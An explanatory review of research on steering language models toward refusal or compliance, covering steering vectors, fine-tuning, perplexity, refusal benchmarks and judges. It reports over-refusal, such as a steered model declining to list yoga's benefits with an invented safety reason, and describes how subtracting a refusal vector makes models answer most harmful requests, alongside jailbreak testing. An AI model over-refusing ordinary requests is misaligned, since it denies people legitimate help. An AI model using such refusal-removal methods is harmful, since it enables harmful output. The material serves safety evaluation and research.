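# Steering a language model toward refusal or compliance with another model's responses

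## What does it mean to shape one model with another model's responses?

A language model that answers the public has to turn down some requests, which is called refusal, and carry out others, which is called compliance. Turning down a harmless request is over-refusal. Developers adjust the balance between refusal and compliance after the model's initial training, often with responses the model did not write. These may come from a stronger model, a human annotator, or a researcher's list of stock phrases. The model whose behavior changes is the target model, and the model that wrote or graded the responses is the source model. Papers on distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, call them the student and the teacher, respectively.

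It is not settled what the target model acquires from the source model's responses. It may acquire a disposition, meaning a tendency to decline harmful requests that holds on new topics, in new wordings and under pressure. It may copy only surface style, such as the source model's habit of opening with an apology. Or it may react to a cue in the prompt, such as the word "kill". These outcomes can look the same on a short list of test questions.

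### Probabilities, policies and whose text it is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate a response, the software draws one token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step:

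π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) treats this distribution as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the full response is a trajectory. These terms are useful because every token changes the state in which the model picks the next one. After "I can't", most of the likely continuations lead to a refusal, while after "Sure, here is", most lead to an answer. The training responses therefore determine which partial texts the model learns to continue.

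Zhao and colleagues call learning on-policy when the model learns from responses sampled from its current policy, and off-policy when the responses come from anywhere else. Under this strict definition, even a model's own responses become off-policy once training has changed the model. Many papers use the term more loosely. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, applies "on-policy" to responses that the model wrote before training began. The looser sense is more useful for asking which model wrote a refusal.

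Even in that sense, the line is blurry. The clearest on-policy case is a response that the target model samples from the bare prompt. A less clear case is a response that the model writes under an added instruction, which is then left out of training. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell a model that the coming prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and fine-tune the model on them without the instruction. The model writes these responses itself, but the instruction changes how likely some refusals are relative to others, and Lee and colleagues derive a bound on that distortion. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies the same model, given a different input, as its own teacher.

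Rephrased text is more of a hybrid, because some of the outside text can remain in it. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the target model an instruction and a reference answer from elsewhere, and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when the model lacks the skill a task demands, its rewrites keep the reference's reasoning patterns, templates and phrasing.

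Other text comes from outside the target model. WildJailbreak, a safety training set from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains harmless prompts made to look like attacks, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Template text needs no source model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) combines each of 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 stock refusals and each of 100 stock openings of compliance, which gives 10,000 examples of refusal and 10,000 of compliance.

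Who wrote a text is only a rough guide to how natural it is for the target model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* tested on 2,000 prompts whether several models gave a higher probability to their own responses than to outside ones. They did so in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

### Three routes from a response to a change in behavior

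*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a well-known test suite, pairs "kill a person" with "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. Suppose a source model responds "I cannot help." to a request for help killing a person and answers the programming question with a correct command. Researchers can use these two request–response pairs on a target model in three ways.

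One way to shape a model with another model's responses is to build a steering vector, a fixed vector that software adds to the model's internal activations while it generates text. Researchers usually compute it by subtracting the average activation on the compliance examples from the average on the refusal examples. What the vector captures depends on where they record the activations. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) use the responses only to sort the requests into two groups, and record activations at the last token of the prompt, before any response begins. A refusal such as "I cannot help" therefore only labels its request, and a differently worded refusal would give the same vector. But the two groups of requests also differ in subject and harmfulness, so the vector may mix those differences with refusal.

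*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) instead pairs each query with a refusal and with an affirmative answer, and includes the response text in the input. Both inputs contain the same query, as in the template method of *C-ΔΘ*, so its subject matter largely cancels out and the remaining difference depends more on the wording of the responses. With either method, steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds the same vector whether the user asks about a person or a Python process.

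Training a prompt also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The common form is a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable input vectors that the researcher places before the user's text. An optimizer tunes these vectors to make "I cannot help." more probable after the harmful request and the command more probable after the harmless one. The exact tokens of the responses matter because they define the target. The tuned vectors are the same for every user, but the model processes them together with the request, so their effect can in principle differ between the two requests.

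Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pursues the same target by changing the weights themselves. For each pair it lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is large wherever the model finds a token of the given response improbable. The loss contains no separate term for the decision to refuse. The opening word, the tone and the full stop all count, each in proportion to how much it surprises the model.

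### Perplexity, and why the same refusal can be easy or hard to learn

Perplexity condenses that surprise into one number. For a response of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

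In an invented example, two models assign probabilities to the four tokens of "I cannot help." Model A gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.52 and a perplexity of about 1.18. Model B gives them 0.05, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, for a product of 0.005 and a perplexity of about 3.76. Model B may still refuse this request 95 times in 100 but begin with "Sorry", so its higher perplexity does not show that it is unlikely to refuse. Without the first token, its perplexity falls to about 2.15. Fine-tuning model B on this refusal would mostly change how its refusals begin, with little effect on which requests it refuses.

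Models differ in how they word refusals. When Röttger and colleagues tested models on safe prompts, nearly all of GPT-4's outright refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models' refusals were longer and more varied.

Measured perplexity rises from a model's own text to outside text, though unevenly. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of solutions to programming and mathematics problems under Llama 3 8B Instruct. On the programming set, average perplexity was 4.83 for human solutions, 1.69 for the model's rephrasings of them and 1.16 for solutions the model wrote itself. On the mathematics set, the averages were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34, so rephrasing brought the text only slightly closer to the model's own. Safety datasets need separate measurements because a refusal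 is much shorter and more formulaic than a proof.

The number matters because improbable tokens may do the most damage. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can learn likely tokens with small changes to its parameters, while unlikely ones require changes that disrupt its existing abilities. Wu and colleagues have some evidence for this. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the human programming solutions cut its scores on other tasks by 34.7% on average. When they excluded tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss, the drop was only 0.2%.

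### Telling style from disposition

A target model that has learned only a style of speaking will reword the refusals it would have given anyway, while one that has learned a cue will also refuse the Python question. To distinguish either from a model that has learned the disposition, researchers have to test it on prompts unlike the training examples, and those prompts can differ in several ways.

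The obvious first test is on new harmful topics. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment, and reserves 410 of them as a test set that may not be used to tune methods. If a model was shaped only with refusals of violent requests, its answers about copyright or disinformation show how far the behavior extends to other topics.

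Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones test for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest has 250 such prompts, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) matches each of 100 harmful behaviors with a benign one on the same topic. Without such prompts, an evaluation can make a method look much better than it is. Lee and colleagues tested a form of refusal training called DirectRefusal on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 66.5% to 11.8% on one benchmark, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 83.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of what the sentence means.

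Models may also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. A request may lack essential information, call for an ability the model does not have, or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers these cases alongside harmful requests. Its main test set has four equal pools: harmful prompts that the unmodified model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, benign prompts it refuses, and benign prompts it answers. To score well, an intervention has to correct mistakes in both directions. Refusing every prompt does not improve accuracy, because the loss on benign prompts cancels the gain on harmful ones.

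Some models fail even the milder test of a reworded prompt. Röttger and colleagues found that minimal edits to a prompt switched a model between refusal and compliance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) goes beyond minimal edits and compares responses to harmful requests in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two.

Pressure means a prompt built to get around refusal, commonly called a jailbreak. WildJailbreak contains plain harmful requests and versions rewritten with tactics real users have tried. It also contains harmless prompts of both kinds, so it can reveal whether a model has merely learned to refuse oddly phrased prompts. Testing with plain requests alone may understate how much less safe a model has become. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on ordinary school mathematics, its rate of safe responses to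 plain harmful requests fell by about 18 percentage points, from 99.8% to 82.1%. With adversarial text appended to the requests, the rate fell by about 34 points, from 88.9% to 54.8%.

That experiment also shows why tests should include tasks unrelated to the training data, since none of the mathematics data concerned refusal. Safety training can in turn affect reasoning. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, training on SafeChain, a safety dataset with responses from a larger model, lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average reasoning score from 45.0% to 39.9%.

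### Counting refusals

All these tests require a way to recognize refusals, and the easiest is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This search can mistake helpful replies for refusals and miss real ones. When a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its helpful reply with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the phrase search used by Röttger and colleagues counted it as a refusal. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, human annotators found that Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused 23.5% and partially refused another 12.5%, but the phrase search detected refusals for only 7.5%. The gap was smaller for Llama 2 with its original system prompt, where the search detected refusals for 98% of the prompts and the annotators found full refusals for 99.5%.

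The size of the error thus depends on a model's phrasing, which is a problem when the experiment gives one model another's phrasing. A target model that adopts its source's stock apology can appear to refuse more often while declining exactly the same requests. Yang and colleagues measure safe-response rates by keyword matching, so those rates also call for some caution. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) selects vectors with an even quicker measure, the probability that the next token is a typical refusal opener such as "I". This makes candidates easy to compare, but many helpful answers also begin with "I".

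A second problem is that phrase matching counts a useless response as a success for the attacker if it doesn't contain a refusal. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods by effectiveness had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden prompts. It gives a refusal zero and scores any other response as the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness. Useless responses are a particular concern for steering because a vector applied too strongly can reduce the output to nonsense. Bodin and colleagues therefore do not count a degenerate response as a change of behavior.

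Most recent work leaves the decision to a model judge, which reads the request and the whole response. On 300 examples that Chao and colleagues used to compare judges, phrase matching agreed with the experts' majority label 56.0% of the time, GPT-4 90.3% and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. The two models came close to the experts' agreement with one another, which was about 95% on the jailbreak examples. A model judge can also catch a response that refuses at first and then complies, a case that Mazeika and colleagues use to screen out weak classifiers.

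Judges do not all measure the same thing. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the resulting code would not run, whereas StrongREJECT gives vague or unconvincing answers a lower score. A steered model that complies clumsily will therefore look more harmful on HarmBench than on StrongREJECT.

Reliability also depends on what a judge is asked to label. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a Claude model and a human annotator labeled 185 responses. Their agreement, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect, was 0.91 on whether a response refused and 0.86 on whether it gave usable harmful content. The manner of a response is much harder to judge. Two human raters in *PsychoSafe* (2026) reached 0.85 on whether a response refused but only 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded, so human labels of the latter are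 a weak standard for checking a judge's accuracy. Reliability also varies with subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence.

A majority vote among several judges is not automatically more reliable than one judge's label. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters, all gave the same label to only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. Those responses came from fifteen benchmarks with different scoring rules, so we can infer little from this figure about refusal alone. Still, a majority vote among judges that disagree this often is weak evidence for a small difference between methods.

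Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers evaluated a method on the same metric it had optimized, and they recommend using a classifier that played no part in developing the method. This advice is especially relevant when a source model has written or graded the training responses. If the source model also judges the evaluation, the target model can score higher by sounding like it.

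## How well do steering vectors built from outside text control refusal?

Steering needs the least data of the three routes, and a few hundred examples are usually enough. It also makes the least use of the source model's responses.

### Subtracting one average from another

To build a steering vector, researchers record the target model's activations on refusal texts and compliance texts at a chosen layer and token. Each activation is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a small Llama 2 model. Let μ₊ be the average over the refusal texts and μ₋ the average over the compliance texts. The vector v should carry the average compliance activation to the average refusal activation, so μ₋ + v = μ₊, which gives

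v = μ₊ − μ₋

Researchers call v a difference-in-means vector. While the target model generates text, software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes toward refusal and a negative one toward compliance.

Suppose that a model's activation has only two numbers. The first governs refusal, the second tracks how violent the subject is, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 3. Two refused requests about violence give (4, 3) and (6, 5), with an average of (5, 4). Two answered requests about cooking give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with an average of (2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 3). When α is 1, adding the vector moves a request for a bread recipe from (1, 1) to (4, 4), and the model refuses it. When α is 0.5, the activation moves to (2.5, 2.5), and the model answers. When α is 10,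 it moves to (31, 31), far from anything that ordinary text produces, where a real model tends to write gibberish.

The second number also changed, so the model now treats a bread recipe as partly violent. Better-matched examples would prevent this. If the answered requests had also been about violence, with activations of (1, 3) and (3, 5), the vector would have been (3, 0) and would have changed only refusal.

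The texts in the two groups may come from GPT-4, a crowd worker or a template, but the activations always come from the target model. The texts affect the result only through the way the target model processes them, so nothing from inside GPT-4 enters the vector. Unlike fine-tuning, building the vector does not train the target model to reproduce GPT-4's sentences.

### Before the response or during it

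When researchers record activations at the last token of the prompt, they use the responses only to sort the prompts into two groups. The groups must then contain different prompts, because identical prompts would give identical averages and a steering vector of zero.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) built a steering vector from instructions alone, without any responses. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the formatting tokens that follow each instruction. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and token, and they kept the one that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing its direction from the activations made them refuse fewer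 harmful ones. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. This invented reason suggests that the vector does more than add a stock apology. However, Joad and colleagues have since found several distinct refusal directions.

Arditi and colleagues sorted prompts by harmfulness. *Refusal Steering* (2025) sorts them by whether they elicit refusal or compliance, and they can also be sorted by the responses already in a dataset. These criteria can sort the same prompt differently. Bodin and colleagues looked at two sets of 128 prompts that are paired with refusals in the safety dataset WildGuardMix. Tülu-3-8B, the model they were steering, refused 91.4% of one set and 79.7% of the other. So when prompts are sorted by a source model's refusals, the refusal group includes some that the target model would answer.

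When researchers record activations on the response, its wording affects the vector. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used the same template as *C-ΔΘ*, which follows everyday instructions with stock openings. For example, "Explain dark matter" appears once with "Sorry I can't" and once with "Sure! Let me". They averaged the activations over the opening, then took the direction along which the centered examples varied most instead of the plain difference.

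The subjects of the instructions cancel out, but all the instructions are harmless, so the vector has no information about which requests deserve a refusal. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues added it for every prompt, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy was a second vector, the condition vector, which they built from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and a matching number of harmless ones. During generation, software measures how closely the current activation aligns with the condition vector c and adds the refusal vector only if the match passes a threshold θ:

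h′ = h + f · αv, where f = 1 if the similarity of h to its projection on c exceeds θ, and f = 0 otherwise

In some layers the comparison is reversed. With the condition in place, the Qwen model answered the question about the euro, although the first "country" it named was the European Union. The prompts used to build the condition vector alone therefore determine what the model refuses, while the stock responses only provide the refusal behavior.

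Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the most widely studied method that records activations after an answer has begun. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes giving the model a multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once by the letter of the other answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at those two letters. Researchers randomize which letter stands for the behavior so that the vector does not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B".

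Longer responses can also form such pairs. For *VSPO* (2026), a small model wrote responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote them in two opposite directions. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of rewrites. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the target model wrote both responses itself, one under an aligned system prompt and one under a malicious one.

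It matters that both groups in pairs like these have the same writer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures how foreign a reference text is to a model by subtracting the activation for the model's own output from the activation for the reference. If GPT-4 had written all the refusals and the target model all the compliant answers, this difference would become part of v, and steering toward refusal would also push the model toward GPT-4's writing style.

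How well a steering vector works can depend heavily on where in the text it is read from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied this position while keeping the intervention the same, and averaged the success rate over three models and four kinds of steering, including refusal. Vectors from the last token of a prompt succeeded in 47.6% of cases, vectors averaged over prompt and answer in 42.6%, and vectors from answers without their prompts in about 20%. These figures use the best strength and layers for each case. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors from the last prompt token still outperformed vectors averaged over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points.

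Ye and colleagues explain this by what the activations represent. The activation just before the response reflects the model's preparation to refuse, while later activations partly reflect a refusal already written. However, this comparison does not isolate position, because the prompts contained an explicit instruction, such as to refuse every question, and the answers alone did not. A further test supports the explanation: removing the component that the prompt-and-answer vectors shared with the before-response direction lowered their success rate by 8 to 22 points. A source model's refusals therefore produce poor steering vectors on their own and better ones when combined with the requests that prompted them.

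*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that position made little difference. It compared seven ways of building a vector, some before the answer and some at it, and none clearly beat the others. But the answers were single tokens in multiple-choice questions, so there could be hardly any difference between starting an answer and continuing it.

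### Seven datasets, two models

If responses are used only to sort the prompts, the choice of dataset should still matter, because each dataset has different prompts. Bodin and colleagues propose that the best choice is the target model's own fine-tuning data, and they call the resulting vector a genesis vector. This data is still outside text. Tülu's fine-tuning data, for example, includes WildJailbreak, whose answers GPT-3.5 wrote.

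Their proof assumes that the activations for the fine-tuning data form a symmetrical, egg-shaped cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes separates refusals from compliances. Sideways deviations within each group then cancel out, so the difference in means is perpendicular to the boundary and gives the shortest step across it. The proof concerns the boundary between two groups of training examples, so it applies to steering only if the model also switches between refusing and complying at that boundary.

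Bodin and colleagues tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose developers have published its training data, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models were fine-tuned from the same base model, but Meta has not disclosed Llama's fine-tuning data. They took 128 examples with refusals and 128 with compliant answers from each of seven safety datasets, and built a vector for each dataset from the activations at the last prompt token. They scaled all vectors to the same length so that a longer vector would not look more effective just because of its length.

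They then tried to change the models' responses in both directions. They subtracted each vector on 100 prompts each from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, where success meant that the model complied. They added it on 100 harmless prompts each from XSTest, from OR-Bench (another over-refusal test) and from Alpaca (a set of everyday instructions), where success meant that it refused. A prompt counts as flipped if any of the tested strengths produces a coherent response of the desired kind, and prompts that already had such a response do not count. The steerability score S gives both directions equal weight:

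S = ½ × (average share flipped on harmful benchmarks) + ½ × (average share flipped on harmless benchmarks)

| Source of the vector | In Tülu's training data? | S on Tülu-3-8B | S on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
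| CoCoNot, rows left out of Tülu's training | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Random direction | – | 0.182 | 0.083 |

The vectors from all seven datasets work far better than a random direction. But S measures a vector's effect at the best strength for each prompt, and no single strength achieves as much. With the WildGuardMix vector, the share of HarmBench prompts that Tülu complied with rose from 3% without steering to 13%, 39%, 80% and 88% as the strength increased. At the strength that gave 88%, 18% of the responses were degenerate, and at the highest strength all of them were.

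A high S means that the vector can make the model answer almost any harmful request and refuse almost any harmless one, not that the model behaves well. The WildGuardMix vector made Tülu refuse 97% of the Alpaca prompts at some strength, although these don't resemble harmful requests. Vectors built from outside text work well for adjusting a model's overall willingness to refuse, but deciding which requests it should refuse takes something extra, such as a condition vector.

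On Tülu, the choice of dataset made a practical difference to only one half of the score, compliance with harmful requests. All seven vectors could induce refusal on at least 99% of the harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts they flipped to compliance ranged from 46% for Do-Not-Answer to 99% for WildGuardMix.

### Does it help that the model trained on the data?

On Tülu, the three datasets from its training data average 0.957 and the four others average 0.891, a gap of 0.066. On Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of these datasets, the same two groups average 0.911 and 0.821, a larger gap of 0.090. The gap on Tülu therefore does not by itself support genesis steering. Bodin and colleagues estimate the difference between the two gaps at 0.024, with a standard error of 0.012.

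Alternatively, some datasets may contain better examples, whichever model researchers steer. The gap and the datasets' ranking should then be about the same on both models, whereas the gap should be larger on Tülu if training on the data helps.

The datasets rank in nearly the same order on both models, with WildGuardMix, HH-RLHF and WildJailbreak in the first three places and Do-Not-Answer last. The smaller gap on Tülu might still hide a benefit of training, because scores so close to 1 have little room to differ. Scoring harmless and harmful prompts separately removes most of this doubt. On harmless prompts, every dataset scores near the maximum on Tülu, which is why its overall gap is smaller. On harmful prompts, where scores have room to differ, Tülu's training datasets have an average advantage of 13.7 percentage points on Tülu and 13.6 on Llama. A benefit of training should have made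 the advantage on Tülu noticeably larger.

CoCoNot offers a more direct test, since part of it went into Tülu's training and part did not. On Tülu, the vector with refusals from the training data scored 0.924, and the vector with refusals that the developers had left out scored 0.928. The first vector's compliance examples were not in the training data, so it is only half a genesis vector. Bodin and colleagues also built the vector that best fits their definition, drawing both refusals and compliances from the CoCoNot portion of Tülu's training data. It did much worse than the other two on Tülu, scoring 0.658, and was also poor on Llama, scoring 0.552.

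The overall gap also depends heavily on one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the gap shrinks to 0.012 on Tülu and 0.039 on Llama. The choice of examples matters too. When Bodin and colleagues drew ten random sets of 128 refusals and 128 compliances from the pooled data, the scores ranged from 0.949 to 0.981 on Tülu and from 0.929 to 0.965 on Llama. They drew only one set from each of the seven datasets, and the published standard errors do not cover this variation. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between datasets are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

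The rival explanation fits these results better, though they do not exclude a small benefit from training. Meta's undisclosed data might resemble Tülu's, and both models share a base. Outside evidence also favors the datasets as the explanation. Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, yet their steerability had a rank correlation of 0.77. But most of those datasets concern different behaviors, so part of the correlation may arise because some behaviors are easier to steer than others.

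How natural the responses are for the target model seems to matter little. Tülu and Llama both gave the refusals in HH-RLHF, which come from an earlier assistant model, a lower probability than any other dataset's refusals, yet HH-RLHF produced the second-best vector on each model. Where Bodin and colleagues recorded the activations makes this less surprising, because an awkwardly worded refusal places its prompt in the refusal group just as well as a fluent one.

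Choosing the most natural responses can even make steering worse. Bodin and colleagues ranked the pooled examples by membership scores, which estimate whether an example was in a model's training data. Most of these scores depend on how probable the model finds the response, so they are closely related to perplexity. On Tülu, vectors built from the top 128 refusals and compliances scored 0.974 to 0.979, compared with an average of 0.966 for random sets. On Llama, vectors built from the top examples by a consensus of the membership scores reached only 0.837, while random sets averaged 0.943.

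Choosing examples with one membership score, Min-K%++, lowered Llama's steerability to 0.489. The top-scoring examples included 29 refusals and 74 compliances from WildJailbreak, but 41 refusals and 5 compliances from CoCoNot. The resulting vector therefore mixed the difference between refusal and compliance with the difference between the two datasets, much as the vector in the bread example mixed refusal with violence.

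Responses that people write for a dataset are no more reliable. Bodin and colleagues also tried the refusal pairs from the original CAA work, in which the dataset's creators wrote both answers to each question. A vector averaged over the answers scored 0.459 on Tülu and 0.089 on Llama. A vector read at the answer letter scored 0.168 and 0.033, no better than a random direction. In one pair, which has little to do with harm, the AI "refuses" by explaining that it has no career aspirations and "complies" by claiming to dream of being a conductor. These vectors also came from a different position in the text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the position.

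These results are all for vectors built from simple averages. Bodin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of data matters as much for vectors trained by gradient descent.

### When steering fails

Most research on the reliability of steering is about behaviors other than refusal and uses multiple-choice questions, so its failure rates are only a rough guide to refusal, but the kinds of failure are still informative.

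A vector may work only on the sort of text it came from. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to build vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related traits such as honesty. The vectors worked on further questions of the same format, but made no obvious difference to the behavior of Llama 3 8B or 70B on 540 new questions that imitated real use. Tan and colleagues tested a milder change, keeping the questions but adding an instruction to the system or user prompt. Their vectors often still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts, which is unhelpful when steering is meant to produce behavior the model does not normally show.

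Refusal seems to be one of the easier behaviors to control with vectors built from outside text. The vectors in Genesis Steering came from safety datasets, and they switched the model between refusing and complying on prompts from five separate benchmarks, including ordinary instructions. One reason may be that safety training has already taught chat models to distinguish strongly between requests to refuse and requests to answer, while they may have no similar distinction for a trait such as openness.

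Hao and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 80 to 100 examples, so the 128 per group in Genesis Steering is reasonable. Using too few examples can damage a model's other abilities. With a vector built from a single example, Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 60.0% relative to the unsteered model. With 55 examples, it fell by 7.4%. The 8B model's score fell by 30.7% with one example and rose slightly, by 3.7%, with 89. These figures seem to conflict with Hao and colleagues' conclusion, based on coherence ratings, that larger models resist such damage better. In their tests of the 8B model, steering also worsened perplexity on almost all topics, even at low strength.

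A vector can also push some inputs the wrong way even when its average effect is in the intended direction. Braun and colleagues tested CAA on 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering made the desired answer less likely, relative to the alternative, for about a third of the inputs. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to irrelevant cues. In some datasets, a vector worked much better when the desired answer was "A", or when it was "Yes", even though the examples used to build the vector had been balanced.

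*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by their activations. In the most common type of failure, the prompt's activation points against the steering direction from the start. This type makes up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts. The steerability score in Genesis Steering would not reveal a push in the wrong direction, because it leaves out prompts that already had the desired kind of response and counts every other prompt whose response doesn't flip only as a failure.

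Researchers can partly predict how well a steering vector will work, before steering with it, by measuring how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. The difference-in-means vector is the average of these differences, and its direction alone doesn't show how much they agree. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points the same way, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from datasets with high agreement had larger effects and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way.

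A second predictor is how well the two groups separate along the vector, measured as the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each group. The refusal data fit this pattern. In Llama's datasets, the top third of examples by Min-K%++ score, which steered so badly, had a separation of 1.99, compared with 2.75 for the full datasets.

Both measures can be computed from the activations alone, so a researcher can use them to compare several sources of outside text without generating any steered responses. Neither measure can correct the problem when a single direction is a poor fit for the behavior. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes much of the unreliability to this poor fit, because CAA adds the same vector to every input while the model may represent the behavior differently from one input to the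 next.

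## Does a steering vector change whether a model refuses, or only how?

Models refuse some requests because they judge them harmful, and others because they lack an ability or information they need, so refusal may well differ from one input to the next. If all these refusals share one direction, a vector derived from any collection of refusals should control them all. Otherwise, a vector may work only on the kind of refusal it was derived from, or it may change only the reason the model gives.

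### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues built one vector for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets cover safety and professional boundaries, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified advice. Two cover missing abilities, two cover missing information, and one, from XSTest, is meant to represent over-refusal. Each vector is the difference between the average activation for 32 prompts that a model should decline and the average for 32 that it should answer, measured just before the response begins.

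On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The vectors for crime and hate speech were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because vectors from different samples of the same set had an average similarity above 0.95. Subject matter doesn't obviously explain them either, since every set covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11.

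To see whether the vectors also act differently, Joad and colleagues used their balanced test of 200 prompts. Half the prompts are harmful and half are benign, and the unsteered model refuses half of each kind. Refusal, over-refusal and accuracy are therefore all 50% before steering.

The table shows refusal and over-refusal on Gemma for five of the vectors at three strengths, and the reason the steered model gave most often.

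| Prompts behind the vector | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 100 | Most common reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as human | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 97% | missing ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 98% / 88% | unclear request (76%) |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | safety or ethics (100%) |
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 100% | safety or ethics (100%) |
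| XSTest | 96% / 24% | 95% / 65% | 100% / 98% | safety or ethics (60%) |

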